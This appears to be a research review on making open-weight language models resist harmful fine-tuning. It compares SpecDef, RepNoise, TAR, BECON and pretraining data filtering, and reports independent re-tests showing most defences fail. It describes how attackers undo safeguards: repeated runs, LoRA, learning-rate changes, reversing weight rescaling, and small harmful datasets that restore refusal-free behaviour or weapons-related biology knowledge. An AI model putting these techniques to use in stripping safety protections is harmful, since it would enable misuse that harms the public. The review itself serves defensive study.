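*OpenMarkX* (2025) applies a related idea to watermarks, which are statistical patterns that identify text as a model's output. It uses text with the opposite pattern to estimate a shift in the weights, and trains the watermark to withstand that shift. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector caught 70% of watermarked text after 300 steps of fine-tuning and 37% after 1,500, compared with at most 48% and 23% for other methods. Training against simulated changes can therefore help preserve behaviour unrelated to harm, though here too the benefit fades with longer fine-tuning.

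Representation noising is poorly suited to protecting a corrected fact. The model needs its internal representation of the Space Needle to answer "Paris", so turning that representation into noise would also destroy the edit. Removing only the link to Seattle wouldn't help much, because a single sentence in the new data can restore it. Dangerous expertise is harder to restore because it consists of many connected facts and skills.

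SEAM could in principle make training on "Seattle" damage the model, but few developers would want that. A company whose dataset happened to include a travel guide might damage its model without knowing why. Self-destruction makes more sense when almost nobody has a legitimate reason to restore the old behaviour through training.

An altered goal would be harder to protect than a fact. Most of these methods require examples of the behaviour to prevent, and a goal can affect what a model does in situations the developer didn't think to include. The old goal may also rely on the same planning and knowledge as useful work, so noise or opposing gradients could harm both. Developers could use TAR and PATCHER to train on choices between actions that serve the old goal and actions that serve the new one, but the methods would have the same weaknesses they showed on refusal, and success on the chosen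 examples wouldn't show that the new goal had survived.

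## Slowing later training by rescaling the weights

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* describes SpecDef, a method that rescales some of a model's weights by a formula, without further training. The rescaling leaves the model's outputs unchanged but makes gradient descent unstable at ordinary learning rates. TAR, RepNoise and SEAM instead train the model further to find weights that resist an attack.

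### Curvature and the largest stable step

Suppose the loss for a single weight w is ½hw², where h is the curvature. The slope is hw, so a step of gradient descent gives

w′ = (1 − ηh)w.

The weight approaches its best value, zero, only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires η < 2/h. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last.

The two-weight network f(x) = abx outputs x when a and b are both 1. If the new data requires an output of 2 at x = 1, the loss is ½(ab − 2)², and its curvature in b is a², or 1. Changing (a, b) from (1, 1) to (1000, 0.001) leaves the output the same for every x, because ab is still 1. But it raises the curvature in b to 1,000,000 and lowers the limit on the learning rate from 2 to 0.000002.

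At a learning rate of 0.1, one step in the original network moves both weights to 1.1 and the output to 1.21, which is closer to 2. In the rescaled network, the slope in b is −1,000, so the same step moves b to about 100 and the output to about 100,000.

A trainer could use a smaller learning rate. At 0.000001, the rescaled network learns the task in one step, which moves b to 0.002 and the output to 2. High curvature slows training only if other weights have to move too. Suppose the task also depends on a third weight with a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, that weight gets halfway to its best value in seven steps. At a rate just below the new limit of 0.000002, it takes about 350,000 steps.

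The ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest is called the condition number. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high condition number doesn't guarantee slow training, because the usual theorems only give an upper bound on the number of steps needed. The same objection applies to the theorems behind SpecDef. In one of them, gradient descent can bring the slope below ε within (LD)²/ε² steps, where L is a bound on the curvature and D is the distance to the solution. Doubling L quadruples this upper bound, but training may finish much sooner.

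According to the formula, increasing D would also slow training. SpecDef rejects this approach because a pretrained model is usually already close to good weights for a new task. It also considers trapping the model at a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in large networks, hard to find and possible to escape.

### From weight matrices to curvature

In a real network, the Hessian takes the place of h. Its largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector of length 1, and this sets the limit on the learning rate. Computing the whole Hessian is impractical for a language model, so *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* relates it to a single weight matrix W. Part of the Hessian often has the form AWC, where A and C depend on the data and the rest of the network. In a three-layer network, for example, the second derivatives that involve the first and third layers contain the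 middle layer's matrix. The theorem states that

σ₁(Hessian) ≥ σ₁(W) · s_A · s_C · cos θ₁ · cos θ₂.

Here σ₁ is a matrix's largest singular value, while s_A and s_C are singular values of A and C. The cosines measure how well the directions that W stretches line up with those that A and C pass on. If the other factors stay the same, multiplying σ₁(W) by 1,000 also multiplies the guaranteed curvature by 1,000. If either cosine is zero, the theorem doesn't guarantee any curvature.

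The researchers checked this on tiny networks whose Hessians they could compute in full. In a three-layer network, raising the middle matrix's largest singular value from 1 to 1,000 increased the average curvature of the output from 1.5 to 580, and the theorem's lower bound rose from 0.3 to 309. To extend the result from the output to the loss, the proof assumes that the model is still far from fitting the new data.

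### The SpecDef algorithm

SpecDef changes the model once, before release:

1. Choose some weight matrices. Most of the language-model tests used five, selected at random from suitable types.
2. Break each one down as W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations (possibly with reflections) and Σ is a diagonal matrix containing the singular values.
3. Multiply the largest singular values, usually the top 25, by a number α. This turns Σ into Σ̃ and W into W′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ.
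4. Insert a new linear layer with the matrix UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ directly after W′.

The new layer cancels the enlargement, because

(UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ)(UΣ̃Vᵀ) = UΣVᵀ = W.

For instance, if W is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, multiplying the first by α = 1,000 gives 3,000 and 1. The inserted layer has diagonal entries 0.001 and 1, so the two layers together still multiply their inputs by 3 and 1. This applies the a·b·x example only to the directions that W stretches most.

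An existing neighbouring layer could sometimes cancel the rescaling, but in most language models the non-linear functions between layers don't preserve scale. Inserting a layer avoids this problem but makes the model larger, up to about twice its original size if SpecDef changes every layer. The calculation takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with about 20 billion weights. Even with α set to a billion, scores on general tests changed by at most one point.

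To choose α, the researchers start from the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns. Computers store weights with limited precision, so a small enough update can round to no change. Many language models learn nothing useful below a rate of about 10⁻⁶, which suggests an α of about a million, though smaller values worked in some tests. The minimum in their relearning tests comes from runs of only 510 steps, so longer training might succeed at lower rates.

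### Relearning dangerous biology

The main experiment tested whether full fine-tuning could restore biology knowledge related to weapons. The researchers trained protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1,020 questions and tested them on 255 others. (An appendix lists the base model as the slightly older Llama 3 8B.) They stopped each run when accuracy passed 60%, after 510 steps, or when the model's perplexity on ordinary text doubled, which they counted as divergence. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

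The table gives the average number of steps over three runs for each learning rate. All the protected models except TAR, RepNoise and Deep Ignorance come from methods for removing knowledge. Deep Ignorance is a model whose developers filtered dangerous text out of its pretraining data. The researchers applied SpecDef, with α set to 10,000, to the model from which ELM had already removed the knowledge.

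| Method | Accuracy at start (%) | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
| RMU | 25.9 | Not reached | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RR | 25.1 | 300 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Not reached | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | Not reached | 223 | 90 | 70 | 50 |
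| NPO | 28.2 | Not reached | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | 27.5 | Not reached | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| SimNPO | 33.7 | Not reached | 63 | 43 | 40 | 30 |
| Deep Ignorance | 40.8 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not reached | 126 |
| SpecDef | 20.4 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

Most of the older methods looked strong at the lowest learning rate. TAR's accuracy was only 30.7% after 510 steps, while the unprotected model passed 60% in 93 steps. But at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, TAR lasted about 66 steps and RepNoise 30, compared with 20 for the unprotected model.

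In this test, SpecDef broke the model before it could relearn anything, rather than slowing relearning. The paper lists its result as 10 steps at every rate, which looks like the worst in the table, because the runs stopped when the model diverged. Their final accuracy was 17% to 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers count this as a successful defence because an attacker wants a working model.

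The older methods don't seem to work by raising curvature. The weight matrices they produced had about the same singular values as the original model's, none above roughly 15. This may be because training is a poor way to find weights with high curvature. In *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026) trained a small digit classifier to increase its curvature while keeping its outputs the same. They tried 29 strengths of the curvature term and three learning rates, but no run did both. A simple rescaling like the one in the a·b·x example raises curvature and keeps the outputs exactly the same.

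### Choosing a large enough multiplier

Most of these tests used AdamW, so the limit of 2/h doesn't apply directly. AdamW's first step moves each weight by about η regardless of the slope. In the rescaled a·b·x network, moving b by η changes the output by 1,000η, compared with η originally. A small increase in scale can therefore make training faster, as the researchers found at low values of α, so a poorly chosen multiplier may be worse than none.

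In an experiment on images, a lower learning rate required a larger α to protect the edit. The researchers took a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion from which others had removed Van Gogh's style, and used LoRA to teach it the style again. With α at 10,000 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the resulting images were 44% less similar to the Van Gogh references than those from an unprotected model, by a measure of visual features. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the same α gave no protection, and the images were slightly more similar to the references than the unprotected model's. Raising α to a million restored protection at that rate, making the images 50% less similar.

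The multiplier α also had to be larger for some kinds of training than for others. When the researchers trained Llama on harmful answers, some runs didn't diverge with α at 10,000, but all diverged within ten steps at a million. For LoRA training of GPT-OSS-20B, 1,000 was too small but 10,000 was enough.

Some optimizers estimate curvature or otherwise adapt to it, so they might be able to take small steps along the steep directions and larger ones elsewhere. The researchers tried three of them. All runs diverged once α reached 1,000 with Sophia, 10,000 with AdaHessian and 100,000 with Muon.

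### The limit against an informed opponent

The paper also proves that this kind of protection can't stop a determined opponent. Under common assumptions about the data and the network's non-linear functions, the only way to raise curvature without limit while leaving the outputs unchanged is to change the weight matrices. A second theorem shows that an opponent who understands such a change can restore fast training with an amount of computation that grows linearly with the size of the model. This applies to any current or future method that raises curvature through the weight matrices.

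The researchers applied SpecDef to all the layers of a model with 360 million weights and measured how much larger the model became when fast training was restored. It became about four times larger when α was 100,000, six times when α was a million and ten times when α was ten million. A developer who multiplies α by 100 therefore makes the opponent's model only two and a half times larger. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases would inconvenience a hobbyist but wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

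SpecDef may be even less secure than this suggests, because it doesn't try to hide the rescaling. Sakamoto and colleagues argue that an informed opponent can detect and reverse simple rescalings with almost no effort. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* recommends the approach mainly for preventing accidents, such as an honest user unintentionally weakening a model's refusals.

### Slowing only the unwanted training

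SpecDef makes training unstable on any data. In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) had earlier tried to raise the condition number for a harmful task while lowering it for a useful one. They analysed a simple case in which a fixed matrix θ transforms the inputs and the attacker trains only a linear layer on top. The Hessian is then θᵀKθ, where K summarises the inputs for the task.

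Suppose K is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 100 for the useful task, and 100 and 1 for the harmful one. Both matrices have a condition number of 100. If θ is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, the useful Hessian has entries 100 and 100, so its condition number falls to 1. The harmful Hessian has entries 10,000 and 1, so its condition number rises to 10,000. But if the two tasks had the same K, no choice of θ could give their Hessians different condition numbers.

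This is a problem for protecting an edited fact. Sentences that place the Space Needle in Seattle look much like other sentences about landmarks, so a change that makes one kind hard to learn will probably affect the other.

Nguyen and colleagues extend the idea to language models with a method called BECON. It raises an estimate of the condition number on harmful data and also tries to make the loss flat there. For the second part, it penalises an attacker's progress in one simulated step, much as Booster does. For a short step of length ρ, that progress is approximately

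ρ‖∇L_harm‖.

The flat region seems to contribute most of the protection. After training on a maths dataset that was 20% harmful data, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers 23.9% of the time. Raising the condition number alone reduced this to 20.1%, flattening the loss alone reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%.

BECON still allowed most ordinary fine-tuning. After training on film reviews, the protected model scored 93.5% and the unprotected one 93.9%. After training on maths problems, the scores were 16.0% and 18.2%, respectively. But BECON didn't withstand long attacks. The next table gives the percentage of harmful answers after training on harmful data alone.

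| Method | 5 epochs | 20 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 54.5 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 15.7 | 55.8 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 27.5 | 52.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful training without preventing it.

### Released models and models still in training

An earlier workshop paper on the same approach, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation* (Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues), describes it as a lock against training on any new task and compares it to digital rights management. Such a lock suits a developer who wants people to run a published model but not retrain it. However, it undermines one of the main benefits of open weights, which is that users can adapt the model. A hospital training it on its own records would face the same obstacle as an attacker.

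Sakamoto and colleagues make this trade-off openly with a different lock, DLR-Lock. They replace each feed-forward module with a long chain of thin layers trained to compute nearly the same function. Someone running the model can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but training has to store information from all of them. They show that the computing time for ordinary fine-tuning grows at least in proportion to d/r, where d is the width of the model's vectors and r is the width of the thin layers. The proof assumes that memory for these modules is the main constraint. None of the informed attacks they tried made training efficient again, but harmless users need the extra computing time too.

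Neither lock helps a developer much if they want to keep training an edited model. They could train a private copy without the lock and publish a locked version each time, but nothing would protect the edit in the private copy. If they trained the SpecDef version instead, a run that diverged would ruin the edited answer along with everything else. They would at least notice the failure and know to go back to the released weights, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can remove an edit while the model still seems to work well.

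## How tamper-resistant models fare in independent tests

Developers usually choose the attacks used to test their own defences. When other researchers have repeated or expanded those tests, most defences have withstood far less training than their developers reported. Filtering dangerous text out of the pretraining data has held up best, although a 2026 re-test casts some doubt on that result too.

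### The 2024 re-tests of RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the models that the developers of RepNoise and TAR had published. The original RepNoise test had fed harmful examples to the model in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues first repeated this test with the same code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as an attacked model without RepNoise.

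Independent researchers also repeated three attacks on TAR, a method for making models tamper-resistant. TAR's developers had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and that the third raised the model's score on dangerous biology questions to about 45%. In the re-test, each attack raised the score above 60% in at least one of five runs. The unprotected model scores about 70% on these questions, and guessing scores 25%.

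Small changes to the fine-tuning set-up weakened the defences further. Attacks on both models succeeded more reliably with a widely used training program than with the developers' own. A slightly different learning-rate schedule made one attack on TAR succeed consistently. Qi and colleagues found that the TAR model produced very large gradients at the start of training, which probably damaged it before it could relearn anything. TAR's protection may therefore have depended on unstable training, which SpecDef was later designed to cause.

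RepNoise and TAR don't seem to have removed what they were meant to remove. After training on 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model again answered many harmful requests. The TAR model regained much of its biology score after training on text that its developers had chosen as safe to keep. Qi and colleagues argue that training on unrelated data couldn't restore knowledge that was gone.

Independent tests also revealed side effects that the original tests had missed. The corrected TAR model often answered basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model, and on one test set it complied with 32% of harmful requests, up from 22%.

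Rosati and colleagues, who developed RepNoise, had already reported in an appendix that the defence withstood three passes through the harmful data with one random seed but failed within one pass with another. Nguyen and colleagues also found that results varied with the seed. After 20 epochs of harmful training, RepNoise beat BECON only with the first seed they tried. With two other seeds, the RepNoise model gave harmful answers 44.4% and 36.9% of the time, compared with 24.6% both times for the BECON model.

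### A common test for 21 models

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same set of attacks. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The other five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had protected, one with TAR and four with methods that train on or disrupt the internal activity behind harmful answers (ReFAT, RR, CRL and LAT).

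The test covers nine kinds of tampering. Two train the model on harmless text, one with full fine-tuning and the other with LoRA. Six are hostile fine-tuning: full fine-tuning and LoRA on harmful examples, training in another language, and three methods that teach the model to respond to a jailbreak. The ninth changes the model's internal vectors while it runs, without changing its weights.

For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings. Among the settings that lowered the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%, they kept the one that produced the most harmful model. Without this cap, some of the worst results would have come from broken models. Qwen3 8B's general score, for example, fell from 59% to 18% in the most harmful run of full fine-tuning. Harmfulness runs from 0 to 1 and depends on whether the model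 complies and how specific and convincing its answers are.

Every model's worst-case score was above 0.74. For undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90, and average scores over hostile attacks ranged from 0.82 to 0.85. Smaller models often scored lower, mainly because their harmful answers were vaguer. In a preliminary test of larger models, Qwen3 32B scored 0.86 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.93.

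The five added defences made little difference to the worst case. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model protected with CRL had an average harmfulness of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended Llama. After hostile tampering, both averaged 0.85, and their worst cases were 0.87 and 0.88. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but its general score was only 18% before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. After hostile tampering, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests. The undefended model refused 10%, and the other four protected models refused about the same share.

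Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, mostly using the developers' recommended settings. The table gives average harmfulness after hostile tampering.

| Defence | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Penalises progress in one simulated harmful step | Within 0.04 of undefended on Llama Instruct and Qwen |
| CRL | Groups the internal vectors for harmful requests together | Within 0.04 of undefended on Llama Instruct and Qwen |
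| RSN-Tune | Trains selected "safety neurons" to refuse | Within 0.04 of undefended on Llama Instruct and Qwen |
| SDD | Trains irrelevant answers to harmful requests | Within 0.04 of undefended on Llama Instruct and Qwen |
| TAR | Simulates longer attacks | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama Instruct, no effect on the others |
| CTRL | Rewrites the training data | At least 0.70 |
| T-Vaccine | Disturbs selected layers during safety training | At least 0.70 |

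CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' general scores from 38–46% to 7–9%. CTRL's method may not have caused its drop, because training on the same data without the method did similar damage. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit from RSN-Tune, even when they used its developers' code.

The defences did better against a weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster for this attack, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 in Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 in Llama 3 8B. A simplified version of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 in Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, all of these defended models had harmfulness scores of at least 0.82.

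### Why developers and outsiders get different figures

Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, outside testers have found that defences withstand several hundred steps at best.

Some of this gap comes from how hard the testers search. An attacker can try many times and keep the best result. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

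1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run of an attack independently has a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 67% in five runs and 99% in twenty. A developer who runs each attack once could easily miss a weakness that an attacker would soon find by repeating it.

An average across attacks can hide a weakness even when the developer has found it, and an attacker would use whichever attack worked best. Qi and colleagues count 28 attacks in the original tests of TAR's biology safeguard, only two of which used LoRA. Both they and TAR's developers found that LoRA largely broke the safeguard. If 26 attacks left a model at 25% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 28%. TAR's results in the 21-model test also look better as an average. With a second grading model, the TAR model averaged 0.41 after hostile tampering, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model.

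The learning rate also matters, as the SpecDef relearning tests showed for TAR. Zloczower and colleagues attacked six defences on Llama 3.1 8B and found that they made almost no difference at the highest of three learning rates. The defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one with 0.528. Their clearest exception was VAA, which concentrates safety training on the examples a model handles worst. On Zephyr, VAA kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but the protected model started with a general score of 43%, against the original's 66%.

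A defence also needs testing against both full fine-tuning and LoRA, since TAR withstood full fine-tuning better than LoRA, although the two were about equally damaging across the 21 models. Average harmfulness was 0.82 for full fine-tuning and 0.81 for LoRA.

The number of training steps is hard to compare across studies because a step may process 8 examples in one study and 64 in another. Researchers also train on different data and define failure differently.

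The way success is measured can mislead. An early version of the TAR model scored no better than guessing on the standard biology test, which uses only the probabilities of the letters A to D. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. A single measurement at the end of training can also miss an earlier peak in harmfulness. For VAA on Qwen3 8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.36 and then fell to 0.24, while general ability fell from 46% to 26%. *TamperTest* therefore monitors the model throughout fine-tuning and summarises the whole run in one number.

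A tester who understands a defence can design a better attack. Qi and colleagues found a reliable attack on TAR by working out why some earlier attacks had failed. Hossain and colleagues searched widely but used the same search for every model, so an attacker who studied a particular defence might get better results than they did.

### Models that never learned the material

Most of these defences act on a model that has already learned what they are meant to suppress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text related to biological weapons before pretraining. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of training, a less strict version used a classifier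 to keep some harmless documents that the strictest filter would have dropped. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models did about as well on general tests as one trained on unfiltered data.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining could withstand. The standard biology test would have measured this poorly, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. So they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options.

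Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' answers about dangerous biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking (also called RR), which scrambles a model's internal processing of a subject after pretraining. Unrelated data can bring back suppressed knowledge, as it did with RepNoise and TAR, but it can't supply facts that the model never learned.

However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with such information in the prompt.

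Filtering training data seems to help models resist fine-tuning that teaches knowledge, but not fine-tuning that teaches tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data without toxic or harmful text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as complying with harmful requests can emerge without the model learning any particular fact.

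The advantage also depends on the attack. In the SpecDef relearning tests, which trained on exam-style questions instead of papers, the filtered model quickly lost its resistance at the highest learning rate. In 2026, Rosati and colleagues trained the filtered and unfiltered models on such questions for 293 steps. The filtered model got 58.5% of its training questions right and the unfiltered one 68.9%. After they rescaled some weights without changing the models' outputs, the filtered model reached 69.3%, and a rescaled unfiltered model learned more slowly than the original filtered one.

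Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance of its own, which seems too strong. On questions outside the training set, the rescaled filtered model scored 54%, while the unfiltered model in its original form scored 60%. With only three runs, this difference is uncertain, but it could reflect a real benefit from filtering. The test was also far shorter than O'Brien and colleagues' attacks and used plain gradient descent. It does show that slow relearning doesn't prove that missing knowledge is the cause.

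Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, asked whether suppression works better during pretraining than after it. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed the most strongly medical documents from the pretraining data, up to 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed text. They measured how much medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives these amounts in millions of tokens.

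| Method | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU after pretraining | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 | 2.09 |

The token filter from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) can remove a medical passage without discarding the rest of the document.

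In the larger model, suppression during pretraining multiplied the amount of text needed by about 20, while RMU multiplied it by only 1.5. Suppression can therefore add a lot to filtering if it starts early enough. One likely reason is that it keeps the model from learning medicine from the remaining documents, so there is less hidden knowledge to recover. Loss on general text hardly changed, though the model did somewhat worse on biology questions than with filtering alone.

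These amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks, but the two studies measured different things. A model can learn to predict medical text fairly quickly and still be unable to answer hard questions about it.

Neither approach can protect an edit, because an edit changes something the model has already learned. To keep a model from learning that the Space Needle is in Seattle, a developer would have to remove every statement or implication of it from the training data and pretrain again. Changing a model's refusals or goals this way would be even harder, because filtering doesn't seem to prevent a model from developing tendencies.

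### Whether raising the cost is enough

Supporters of these methods can argue that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Qi and colleagues accept that the defences they broke may still make attacks harder in some cases. They compare this to a safe's rating, which might certify that it can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Unlike a burglar, though, someone training a downloaded model doesn't have to worry about being interrupted.

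The computing for these attacks costs little. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that the 10,000 steps in O'Brien and colleagues' test cost about $200. That seems plausible, since O'Brien and colleagues report about 17 hours on two GPUs. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Training Glarou and Jaggi's largest model on 2.09 million tokens takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations by the usual rule of thumb. A modern data-centre GPU can do that in under a minute.

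O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 training steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle would be getting good training data. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity dataset used in many of these tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find experts to help. This is a rough guess, because they haven't measured how much data an attacker would need.

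This argument is much stronger for filtering than for the other defences. An attacker needs expert data to teach a model something it never learned, but unrelated text may be enough to recover knowledge that a defence has only suppressed. Removing refusals doesn't require expert data either. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmful examples were enough to remove them, even with many layers frozen.

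A safeguard also has to be removed only once, because whoever removes it can publish the altered model for everyone else, and the original developer can't recall the copies.

Larger models may take more computation to attack, but there is little evidence on how quickly the amount grows with model size. The forum post's author knew of no rigorous studies. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests on small models, undoing suppression took five times as many tokens in the largest model as in the smallest, while undoing ordinary filtering took slightly fewer. Each token also takes more computation in a larger model. It isn't clear whether either trend in token counts continues in models hundreds of times larger.

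Making a protection harder to remove helps most against people who aren't trying very hard to remove it, or who would do so by accident. Booster's result on Qwen3 8B and CRL's result after ordinary fine-tuning both suggest that a defence can make accidental damage less likely. Qi and colleagues count this as progress, provided that developers say clearly what kind of training their defence can withstand.

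*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the full range of tampering, and that developers should treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release. *Open Technical Problems* found only one frontier open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests.
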